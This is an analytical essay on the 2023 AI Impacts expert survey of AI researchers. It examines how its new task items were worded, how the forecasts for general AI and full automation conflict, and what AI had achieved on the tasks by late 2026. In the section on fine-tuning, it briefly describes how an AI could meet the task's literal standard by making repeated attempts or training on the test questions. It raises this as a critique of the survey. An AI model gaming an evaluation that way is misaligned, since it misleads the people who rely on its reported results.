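Grace and colleagues drew the 25% to 75% bands on the same chart, again without numbers. The HLMI forecast roughly indicates their width. Adamczewski reads that curve as reaching 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so its 25% and 75% points should fall about 10 and 70 years after the survey. If the task curves have the same shape, the band runs from about 2028 to 2058 for replication, 2030 to 2072 for wiring, 2031 to 2078 for the paper and 2034 to 2101 for the mathematical problem. These end dates may be too late, because respondents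 probably answered "never" or "in several centuries" more often for HLMI than for these tasks. For the three tasks expected soonest, the chart's axis is marked only to 2043, so their bands probably end by about then.

Even on this rough estimate, the forecast for the machine-learning paper is too spread out for 2042 to summarize it well. It gives about a one in four chance that AI could write such a paper by the early 2030s, and about the same chance that it still couldn't in the late 2070s.

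### All but four, or all but six?

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that all but four of the 39 tasks fall within ten years, but in the next paragraph they list six that don't: the four later tasks in the table above, finding the equations of a virtual world (12 years) and proving publishable theorems (22 years). In the journal version, they leave out the list and give the number of exceptions as six, which is correct for the published dates.

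Neither paper explains where the four came from. The horizons for replication and the virtual world, both 12 years, may have been ten or less in an earlier run of the analysis, which would have left only the four tasks at 17 years or more. Or someone may have counted only the new tasks, since four of the six are new. Nothing in the two papers favors one explanation over the other.

The count depends heavily on the question's framing. In a blog post about the 2016 results, Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the framing. The 2023 count combines both framings. With the fixed-probabilities answers alone, the two tasks at 12 years might well have fallen within ten years.

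Adding the new tasks also makes the drop in the number of distant tasks since 2016 look smaller. In 2023, researchers expected four of the seven new tasks to be more than ten years away, compared with two of the 32 older ones. By the published horizons, 12 of those 32 were more than ten years away in 2016. The total therefore fell from 12 to six, while the number among the original 32 tasks fell from 12 to two.

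### Whole jobs from a short brief

Grace described the original 32 tasks as "narrow, relatively well defined". Most of them have a clear input and output, such as a recording and its transcript or a question and its answer. The games have fixed rules and a score. The new tasks are closer to assignments a manager might give an employee. To build a payment website, for example, the AI has to plan the site, write several kinds of code that work together, connect the site to a payment service, test it and fix what fails.

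All seven descriptions include the phrase "without more input from humans" or something very close to it. Only one of the older tasks, proving publishable theorems "autonomously", has a similar condition. The condition matters because a long piece of work gives people many chances to fix the AI's mistakes. If a programmer using an AI model to build a website notices that the checkout button does nothing, tells the model, and gets a corrected version, the result would not count, even if the model wrote every line of the code.

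In this respect the tasks are harder than the equivalent human jobs. Web developers ask clients what they want, and electricians ask owners where to put the sockets. An AI that asks even one such question seems to fail the condition, at least on a literal reading.

In other respects the tasks are easier. Many of the older ones require the AI to match or beat some group of people, such as the best Go players or a typical listener, but none of the seven does. The AI may also take much longer and cost far more than a human worker, because the only limit on time or money in the descriptions and the general definition of "feasible" is that a lab must be able to implement the task in less than a year. It's also unclear how reliable the AI must be. If it builds one sound payment site in ten attempts, respondents would disagree about whether the task is feasible.

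### Testing the wording on hard cases

#### The payment account

A website can't take real card payments until someone opens an account with a payment company, and payment companies generally have to verify the identity of the business and the people behind it. An AI has no passport. Whether that matters depends on how one reads the description:

- If the specifications include the login details for an account that a person has already opened, the AI only has to connect the site to it.
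- If a working test mode is enough, the AI can show that the site "can handle" payments without moving any money.
- If the AI must open the account itself, the task may be impossible for legal reasons, however good the AI is at programming.

The first reading seems the most sensible, because any client would have to give a human developer the account too. The definition of HLMI excludes work for which being human is itself an advantage, but the task items do not. A respondent who took the third reading could reasonably have given a very late date or answered "never".

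"From scratch" also requires judgment. It can hardly mean that the AI must create its own card network, since the description includes payment integration, which implies connecting to an existing one. "Secure" is harder to judge because a site may work in a demonstration and still expose customers' card numbers. A fair test would therefore include a security review as well as a few successful purchases.

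#### A fine-tune that gains a fraction of a point

The fine-tuning task requires an improvement on a benchmark but sets no minimum. On a literal reading, an AI would succeed if its fine-tuning raised a model's score from 60.0% to 60.2%.

Two extra correct answers are very weak evidence that the model is better. With 1,000 questions and a score of about 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

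A different set of questions of the same kind could easily have reversed the result. The AI can also make several attempts, and if a useless fine-tune is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, at least one of five independent attempts will raise it 97% of the time. Because the benchmark is predetermined, the AI can't try many benchmarks and choose one that went up, but it can still make many attempts on the same benchmark. The description also doesn't rule out training on the test questions, which would raise the score without making the model more useful.

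Grace and colleagues cite this task as an example of "AI-driven AI progress". That description is fair if respondents imagined a gain that would matter to a researcher. An AI that met only the literal standard would contribute very little to AI research, because it would be applying a known procedure to an existing model.

#### Any flaw, any problem on the list

The security task has a similarly low literal standard. The project must have over 100,000 users, but the flaw can be minor, and the project's maintainers don't have to accept the patch. The description doesn't require the flaw to be new, though "find" suggests that the AI shouldn't just look it up in a public list. A respondent who pictured a serious, unknown flaw in a heavily used program would have given a later date than one who pictured a small mistake in neglected code. This may partly explain why the task has a later date than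 the Putnam competition.

The charts label the mathematical task "Millennium Prize", which makes it sound harder than it is. The AI needs to solve only one problem from the list it receives, so it could choose the easiest. The task description gives the Millennium Prize problems as one example of a suitable list, and also mentions a book of unsolved problems. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and six were still unsolved when the survey took place.

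The famous problem requires only one proof, while the theorems task requires routine success. The 2023 forecast still puts the famous problem five years later (2050, compared with 2045 for the theorems task), so respondents apparently thought its difficulty outweighed the need for only one success.

#### A paper that could be accepted

The machine-learning paper has to be good enough that it "could be accepted" at a leading conference. As with the Top 40 song, it doesn't actually have to be accepted, and acceptance wouldn't prove its quality, because reviewers often disagree and weak papers sometimes get through. The human supplies the research question, so the AI doesn't have to find a promising topic, which many researchers would consider one of the hardest parts of the job.

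The difficulty of the replication task depends most on which study is chosen. Some conference papers come with complete code that runs on one computer in an afternoon. Others leave out important details or need thousands of processors to replicate. "Given a study" could mean any study or one that the testers pick, and the task is much easier under the second reading.

### From fine-tuning to original research

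Three of the new tasks are about machine learning. Researchers predicted that AI would be able to fine-tune a model by 2028, replicate a study in 2035 and carry out an original study in 2042, which is a sensible order. Fine-tuning has a standard procedure and a score that shows at once whether it worked. To replicate a study, the AI must also work out what the original researchers did, fill in what they left out and decide whether its results match theirs. An original study, unlike a replication, has no known result to aim for, so the AI must design experiments that would answer the question and recognize when a surprising result is caused by a bug.

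A system that can conduct a publishable study can almost certainly also fine-tune a model, so the forecasts would make little sense in any other order. The length of the gaps between them, at least seven years and then seven more, is harder to justify.

A simple model shows what the first gap implies. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, the AI makes a fatal error with probability $e$ at each step, and it can't recover from errors. It then completes half of its attempts when

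$$(1 - e)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or roughly} \quad e \approx \frac{0.69}{n}$$

The error rate has to fall to 6.7% for a task of 10 steps and to 1.4%, about a fifth of that, for a task of 50 steps. If replication takes five times as many steps as fine-tuning, the AI's error rate must halve about 2.3 times between the two dates. With one halving a year, the gap would be a little over two years. A gap of seven years implies that each halving takes about three years, which is slow for a field that respondents mostly described as speeding up. The model shows that a much longer task need not come much later, but it can't show that the seven-year gap is wrong, because real AI systems can catch some of their own mistakes and real tasks differ in kind as well as in length.

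The second gap is seven years. Writing is unlikely to explain it, because respondents expected AI to write good history essays very soon and a bestseller by about 2030. Running experiments doesn't explain it either, because replication already requires that. That leaves learning to design a study and draw sound conclusions from it. Seven years for this seems reasonable, or even short, if research judgment is rare and hard to train, but too long if a typical conference paper is mostly careful execution, especially since the human has already provided the question.

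Respondents know far more about these three tasks than about folding laundry or wiring houses, since nearly all of them write papers of this kind and many must have tried to reproduce someone else's results. It is unclear whether this knowledge improved their forecasts. People who do a job know about difficulties that outsiders miss, but they may also be reluctant to believe that a machine could soon do it.

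The gaps also don't represent anyone's considered view of how long one step would take after another. Each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, so the chance of seeing any particular pair was

$$\frac{4 \times 3}{39 \times 38} \approx 0.8\%$$

Among 2,778 people, that is about 22. Only about one person would have seen all three machine-learning tasks. The three dates come from almost entirely separate groups, so very few respondents had any reason to make their answers consistent.

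Small differences between the dates could be due to chance. If answers about two tasks varied as much as those about publishable theorems, with about 250 people answering for each, the difference between the two dates would have a standard error of around two years. The seven-year gap between replication and the original study is too large to dismiss as chance, but the two-year gap between wiring a house and writing a machine-learning paper is small enough that we can't tell from the survey which of those respondents expected first. We also can't tell whether machine-learning specialists and other AI researchers disagreed about the new tasks, because the published comparison of venues covers only the older ones.

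### No earlier dates to compare

Only the 2023 survey included these seven tasks, so the surveys don't show whether forecasts for them changed. For example, researchers forecast 2028 for a payment website, but in 2022 they might have given an earlier date, a later one or the same one.

The seven tasks were new in 2023, so they have no earlier predictions for comparison, and results for similar tasks are a poor basis for estimating them. The date for simple Python code moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so it's reasonable to guess that the date for a payment website would perhaps have done so too, but not by how much. The dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so a new task that behaved like a typical old one could easily have moved either way. The new tasks also aren't typical, because the organizers wrote them in 2023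 with that year's AI in mind. A question about fine-tuning an open-source language model would have meant little to most researchers in 2016.

The main chart in the journal paper shows how forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023, and its caption begins with the statement that many milestones "moved substantially earlier". The chart includes all 39 tasks, but the seven new ones have only a 2023 date. A reader who looks at the headline rather than the symbols could mistakenly assume that forecasts for the new tasks moved earlier, as they did for most of the others.

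The order of the chart can also mislead readers. Tasks are sorted from the largest drop to the smallest, and the new tasks come last in each panel because they have no drop to sort by. In the panel of sooner tasks, this puts them next to StarCraft II and LEGO, whose dates moved later. A reader who assumes that position shows change would wrongly conclude that the forecasts for payment websites and fine-tuning had moved later by more than any others.

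Prose summaries have also failed to separate the new tasks from the older ones. In its blog post on the results, AI Impacts mentions the payment website and fine-tuning under the statement that "Time to most narrow milestones decreased", though neither had an earlier forecast. The same sentence includes imitating a particular singer, a task whose forecast date did move earlier. VentureBeat likewise listed the two new tasks with older ones such as translation and best-selling fiction.

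The forecasts for these two tasks may also be quoted more often than the others. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint, and the only one that quoted any task forecasts quoted just these two.

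## Do the task dates agree with the dates for general AI and for whole jobs?

The task dates agree only partly with the dates for general AI and for whole jobs. In 2023, researchers forecast HLMI, which covers every task, for 2047. But they gave 2050 for solving one famous mathematical problem, even later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers, and 2116 for FAOL. The HLMI forecast also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the average task forecast moved only one year earlier. This difference mostly disappears when one compares how long researchers expected to wait instead of the dates they gave, but the conflicts between the dates are harder to explain.

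### The dates in each survey

Grace and colleagues give the HLMI and FAOL dates as numbers for all three surveys, but they show the later surveys' dates for the four occupations only in charts. For those dates, the table gives limits inferred from the text and the order of the charts.

| Forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
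| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Truck driver, 50% chance | 2027 | between 2027 and 2035 | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson, 50% chance | 2031 | later than in 2023 | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon, 50% chance | 2053 | up to 13 years later than in 2023 | after 2053 |
| AI researcher, 50% chance | about 2096 to 2140 | 13 to 48 years later than in 2023 | after surgeon, before 2116 |

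The 2016 range for AI researchers comes from a regional breakdown in the 2018 paper, which gives 80 years for respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The paper also puts FAOL 122 years away, which confirms the 2138 in the table. The text of the 2025 paper gives 2136, apparently by mistake.

Grace and colleagues write that forecasts for all four occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but truck driver seems to be an exception. In their chart of changes, it falls between assembling LEGO and folding laundry, which both moved later. The expected wait for truck drivers also grew by 0.1 years in the fixed-probabilities group.

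The FAOL dates are based on far fewer answers than the HLMI dates. There were 97 answers about FAOL and 259 about HLMI in 2016, 202 and 461 in 2022, and 774 and 1,714 in 2023. Between the first two surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 to 38 years, while the expected wait for FAOL rose from 122 to 142. With so few answers about FAOL, chance could explain much of that rise.

### Why HLMI moved 13 years and the tasks only one

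Tasks that researchers already expected soon had much less room to move earlier than HLMI did. A 37% cut takes 14 years off a 38-year wait but only three years off an eight-year wait, so it is fairer to compare the percentage by which each wait fell.

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 (years) | Wait in 2023 (years) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 38 | 24 | 37% |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 142 | 93 | 35% |
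| HLMI, 10% chance | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Average of the 32 tasks (estimate) | 7 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 22% to 29% |

The task row is an estimate because most of the later task dates appear only on charts. It is based on the average wait having fallen by about two years. The limits on the 2023 dates put the average wait that year at no more than about 7.2 years, so it fell by at least 22%. A 37% fall would require an average wait of only 3.4 years in 2023. Since nine of the tasks were about seven years away or more, the other 23 would then have to average little more than one year, which is far too short for a group that includes folding laundry.

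If the tasks had matched HLMI's 37%, their dates would have moved about two years earlier instead of one. The difference in scale therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 12 years between the two changes. Sampling error in the task average could explain part of the remaining year.

Scale doesn't explain everything, though. In 2023, the expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems was 22 years, almost as long as the wait for HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities group, the wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The wait for the theorems hardly changed, with an interval from 7.4 years longer to 7.2 years shorter. The two intervals don't overlap, so researchers seem to have revised their views of general AI more than their views of this similarly distant task. Perhaps they took the new language models as evidence that one system could learn many kinds of work,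 but didn't expect it to master research mathematics much sooner.

Among the occupations, the same group shortened its expected wait by 3.5 years for retail salespeople, 5.9 for surgeons and 21.8 for AI researchers, with the later dates again moving more.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

Researchers expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come 77 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. A job seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts goes further and argues that FAOL must come first, since jobs cover only some of the tasks that HLMI requires.

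The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Adamczewski reports that, at the median in 2023, the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70, while the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

Something about the two questions must have produced the difference in the answers. AI Impacts put the questions to different people, but it assigned them at random, and a difference this large between groups of several hundred is not due to chance.

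The order of the questions is a likely cause. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated and given a date for it. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group's median for FAOL was 90 years, close to its median of 100 years for that occupation. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt and may never have considered which task would be hardest.

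Respondents' choices of the last occupation to be automated may have pushed the dates even later. In 2023, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Many respondents had apparently picked work like their own. They know its difficulties well but may overestimate them.

Looking for the hardest case is a sensible way to estimate when AI will be able to do "all" jobs, because the last job determines the date. But it is just as sensible for "every task", so it can't justify giving the two different dates.

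Other explanations account for less of the gap:

- **Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Adamczewski reads the published FAOL curve as reaching 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. For a permanent halt to progress to explain this, researchers would have to put the chance of one by 2051 at 60% or more. By 2110 the curves stand at about 50% and 80%, which implies a chance of only 38%, and the chance that a permanent halt has happened can't fall over time. Temporary setbacks would fit better, but researchers would have to expect very long ones.
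- **Physical work.** In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they consider jobs but not when they consider tasks. Yet respondents expected AI to wire a house by 2040, and they dated AI researcher, a desk job, later than surgeon.
- **Adoption.** Respondents may have dated the year when machines replace workers, not the year when they could. In *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor expects FAOL slightly after HLMI because adoption follows feasibility, and mentions costly robots and legal constraints. This is an easy misreading, but the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and reminded them when it asked for the last occupation.

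Questions that mention jobs can still get dates in this century. In early 2017, the AI professor Toby Walsh asked AI experts when a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, their median date for a 50% chance was 2061, the same as the HLMI date in the 2016 ESPAI. This is only weak evidence that the sequence of questions matters more than the wording, because "most" professions is an easier standard than all of them.

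Grace and colleagues also estimated progress in a third way, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At that pace, the median time remaining in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But these answers concern separate research areas, and nobody knows how many of them must reach human level before AI can do everything.

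### Tasks and jobs that come after HLMI

Anyone who thinks HLMI will exist by a certain year should think it at least as likely that AI will be able to do any particular task by then. For each respondent and every time $t$, a consistent set of curves therefore satisfies

$$F_{\text{HLMI}}(t) \le F_{\text{task}}(t)$$

If this holds for every individual, it also holds for the average of their curves, so no task should have a later median date than HLMI. Because questions were assigned at random, the same should be true when different people answered the task and HLMI questions, apart from sampling error.

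The unsolved mathematical problem fails this test by three years. Chance could explain a difference that small for a task with about 250 answers. The instruction about disruption could also explain it, because it applied to HLMI but not to the tasks.

There is also a good logical reason to date these problems shortly after HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task better than human workers, who had not solved these problems either. A machine could therefore be better than every mathematician and still need a few years to solve one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the theorems, since mathematicians publish them all the time, but the theorems' date of 2045 passes the test anyway.

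The dates for surgeons are harder to reconcile. In 2016 surgeons were dated to 2053, eight years before HLMI, so the two dates were consistent. By 2023 HLMI had moved to 2047, while the date for surgeons was later than in 2016. It now falls at least six years after HLMI, when it should come no later. A preference among patients for human surgeons would not explain this, because the questions about HLMI and occupations both exclude advantages that come simply from being human.

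Respondents may have understood an occupation to be more than a collection of tasks. A surgeon, for example, takes responsibility for a patient, decides which operation to perform and coordinates a team. But this does little to reconcile the definitions, because deciding and coordinating are tasks too, and if responsibility requires a human, the exclusion should cover it.

The job of AI researcher fails the test in every survey, and in 2016 some answers about occupations also conflicted with each other. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI researchers to be automated in 109 years and all occupations in 104, even though AI researcher is one of those occupations. The same people were asked both questions, so the conflict can't come from a difference between groups, unless some people skipped one question. The sample was also small, so the five-year difference isn't strong evidence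 by itself, but it suggests that people don't reliably check such distant dates against each other.

### From writing a paper to automating the researcher

In the 2023 survey, the date for AI to write a publishable machine-learning paper was 2042. The date for automating AI researchers was between 2053 and 2116, so the gap is at least 11 years and could be several decades.

The order makes sense because the occupation includes much more than the paper. To automate it, machines must also choose the research questions, build and maintain the tools, and judge which results are worth pursuing, all better and more cheaply than people.

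Whether a gap of decades is too long depends on how hard the rest of a researcher's job is. If most of the difficulty is in running and interpreting experiments, a system that can produce a good paper can already do the hardest part, and it might soon do the rest as costs fall. AI that could do research might also speed up the remaining progress. But if the difficulty is in finding directions that other researchers have missed, a system could write acceptable papers for a long time without replacing the people who decide what to study.

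The HLMI forecast gives an even chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including every task in AI research. That is five years after the forecast date for the paper. Respondents from the same population therefore implied a gap of at most five years when asked about all tasks, and more than 11 when asked about the occupation. Neither figure is a direct estimate, because respondents were never asked how long AI would take to get from the paper to the whole job.

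### What this means for quoting a single date

For general AI, researchers in the 2023 survey who were asked about tasks (HLMI) gave a date of 2047, while those asked about occupations gave 2116. This 69-year difference is far larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It is therefore accurate to say that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047 only if one adds that the question was about tasks.

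Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Of the 20 articles that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and 13 gave neither. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline HLMI figure was biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions with equal weight. The median of the pooled curves gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, and Adamczewski advises quoting 2048 and 2103 instead of 2073. Pooling prevents writers from choosing whichever question suits them, and the wide range represents researchers' views more fairly. But pooling can't show which question gives the better forecast, and 2073 is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers.

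This problem affects the near-term task dates less. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that it was unclear whether people answer the task questions more as they answer the HLMI question or more as they answer the occupation questions. The difference seems to matter little for work that respondents expect AI to do soon. In 2023, their dates for retail salespeople and truck drivers fell between 2031 and about 2035, which fits well with 2028 or earlier for telephone banking and 2033 or earlier for folding laundry. The serious conflicts begin with dates around the middle of the century. A forecast of 2045 for publishable theorems can still be compared with earlier answers to the same question, but its distance from the HLMI date is a poor guide to how close such a system would be to general AI.

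## What had AI done on these tasks by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI had helped to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey had put this task furthest away, with a median date of 2050. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. But the survey's wording excludes human help along the way, and Alpöge guided part of the search.

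The results below concern mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether a robot can fold laundry, wire a house or win a five-kilometer race, or whether AI can write a bestseller.

| Task | 2023 median date | Evidence by late 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Met in substance, with human help |
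| Publishable theorems | 2045 | Solutions to hundreds of open problems | Unsettled, because the AI must also choose the theorems |
| Putnam competition | by about 2033 | 94% on a benchmark of very hard problems | Very probably feasible |
| Fine-tuning a language model | by 2028 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person three hours | Probably feasible on a literal reading |
| Payment website | by 2028 | The same | Plausible for a small site |

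### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, so it belongs on a list of long-standing unsolved problems. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself said it was far from ready.

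Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the result, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. They also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Both checks take far less work than reading the proof.

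MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, endorsed the proof the next day. According to Williams, independent mathematicians ran it through several different proof-checkers, so a bug in one checker could not have let a false proof through.

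The Association for Human Mathematics still objected, arguing in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty and that no human being could reasonably claim to understand it. The independent checks largely answer the first objection, but the second is harder to dismiss. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". However, the survey task was to solve a problem, and its description doesn't require people to understand the solution.

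### How much Alpöge steered the work

Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), describes the help Claude had. The two had worked together for months. Alpöge had them try to combine two quite different ideas that were both present in a "toy setting", a simpler version of the problem, and then guided them to the right situation for trying the same thing. From there Claude did most of the work and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

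A large part of mathematical research is choosing a promising simpler problem and seeing how to carry its ideas over to the harder one. A person who did this for a colleague would expect to be a co-author. So the proof doesn't fit the survey's wording, even though Claude seems to have supplied the most surprising steps. Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) fairly calls the result "AI-assisted".

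Alpöge's account is also the main evidence about who did what. It is a short personal statement by an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits if Claude gets the credit. Anyone can misjudge their own part in a long collaboration. More importantly, even an accurate account couldn't show whether Claude would have found the proof without guidance.

Anthropic could test this by giving the model only a problem's statement and letting it run many times. The Riemann hypothesis would now be a poor choice unless the model predates the proof and can't look it up. A problem that is still unsolved would work just as well.

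Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that after earlier successes people could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of general ability because so many people had named it in advance. The survey task, though, allows AI to solve whichever famous problem is easiest.

There were other candidates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI appeared to have solved another Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The September result was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd noted in October that nobody had formally validated it and that validating it could take several years. Williams reports that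 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann announcement.

With so many problems solved, a leading lab could probably get AI to solve at least one long-standing problem unaided. That ability would meet the survey's definition of feasible even if no lab ever published a demonstration. Labs have little reason to work without mathematicians just to demonstrate it, because a mathematician's help is easy to get and improves their chances on the problems they care about.

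### When the task became feasible

The definition of "feasible" also gives a lab a year to do the task, which makes the date earlier. Anthropic had its proof by November 20, 2026, so in late November 2025 a leading lab was less than a year from producing one. If Alpöge's help is acceptable, the task was feasible about two years after the 2023 survey, rather than the 27 years that researchers had forecast.

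This is a very literal reading. Nobody could have known in November 2025 that the work would succeed, and many respondents probably took "could implement" to mean that a lab already knew roughly how to do it. If so, the date of the announcement is a safer choice. A year's difference hardly matters for a forecast of 2050, but it would matter a lot for tasks that researchers expected by 2028.

### Publishable theorems and the Putnam competition

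The Riemann proof is weaker evidence that AI can do the publishable theorems task, although researchers expected AI to do that task sooner. The task requires AI to come up with the theorems itself and prove them routinely, without help, whereas Riemann came up with this one. The hundreds of other solutions make it more plausible that AI can prove such theorems routinely, but they also answer questions that people had already asked.

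Claude may have met part of this requirement, since a long proof contains many intermediate results that someone has to think of. Alpöge described one of the two ideas in the toy setting as "already new and shocking" because it greatly simplified a celebrated earlier result. That simplification might well be publishable by itself, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it.

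It's also debatable whether the proof counts as "publishable" without a readable paper. The editors of any top journal would want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the theorem is publishable in the ordinary sense. But an editor could reasonably refuse 17 million lines of code that referees can't follow. If journals in 2023 required an explanation that other mathematicians can learn from, the Association for Human Mathematics has identified a real gap between this proof and a publishable one.

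The Putnam competition, whose problems have known solutions, is much more clear-cut. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch, consists of difficult math problems with known answers. Todd reports that the best AI score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

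Putnam judges grade written proofs. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't show that AI can write good ones, but the Riemann proof does. It would be very strange if systems that could do both couldn't match talented undergraduates on a six-hour exam, so the Putnam task was very probably feasible by late 2026, several years before the latest date consistent with the 2023 chart.

### Programming tasks

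Two of the tasks that researchers expected AI to do by 2028, building the payment website and fine-tuning a language model, are software projects. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks, which is the task length, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it reached three hours in April, and six hours by the end of the year looked achievable.

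A rough calculation shows what these figures might mean for longer projects. If the AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its chance of finishing a project of $L$ hours is

$$p = 0.8^{L/H}$$

where $H$ is the 80% time horizon.

| Length of project for a skilled person | Chance of success with a 3-hour horizon | Chance of success with a 6-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
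| 8 hours | 55% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 55% |
| 40 hours | 5% | 23% |

A developer could probably build a small shop that uses an existing payment service in a day or two, so AI would have a reasonable chance of doing it in one attempt. A larger site might take weeks. Even if AI had only a 5% chance of building one per attempt, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. This approach may be too unreliable to count as feasible, and if a person has to find the good site among the 50, that may count as human input.

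The calculation could underestimate AI because, like the earlier model of tasks with many steps, it ignores AI's ability to fix some of its own mistakes. A lab could also spend its year building a system for this one purpose, whereas METR tests models on a wide range of tasks. But the calculation could also overestimate AI, because real projects can be messier than test tasks.

Fine-tuning is probably easier. A skilled person might need a few hours, not counting computing time, to download an open-source model, run a standard training program and score the result. Under the literal standard, any improvement counts, so a system with a three-hour horizon should usually manage it. A large, genuine improvement could take far longer.

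The same extrapolation is of little use for judging whether AI could replicate a machine-learning study or write a new one. Those projects can take people weeks or months, far outside the range the time horizon measures, and a good paper also depends on judgment that is hard to score. Direct tests on whole papers would be much better evidence.

### Forecasts made after 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in December 2024, less than two years before the Riemann proof. Todd reports that the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. The expected wait had grown from 27 years to about 30.

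The increase may not mean much. If the 1,580 respondents again answered four questions each from a list of 39, about 160 of them estimated when AI would do this task. Estimates from two samples of this size could easily differ by a few years by chance. It's also unclear whether Todd's "median estimate" is the 50% point of the averaged curve, as in the earlier waves, or the median respondent's answer. Either way, there's no sign that researchers had begun to expect rapid progress on such problems.

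Forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, came closer. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a date for even odds at least ten years earlier than the ESPAI's. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since the panel's question allows human help. The Riemann proof therefore counts under the panel's question without any need to settle Alpöge's role.

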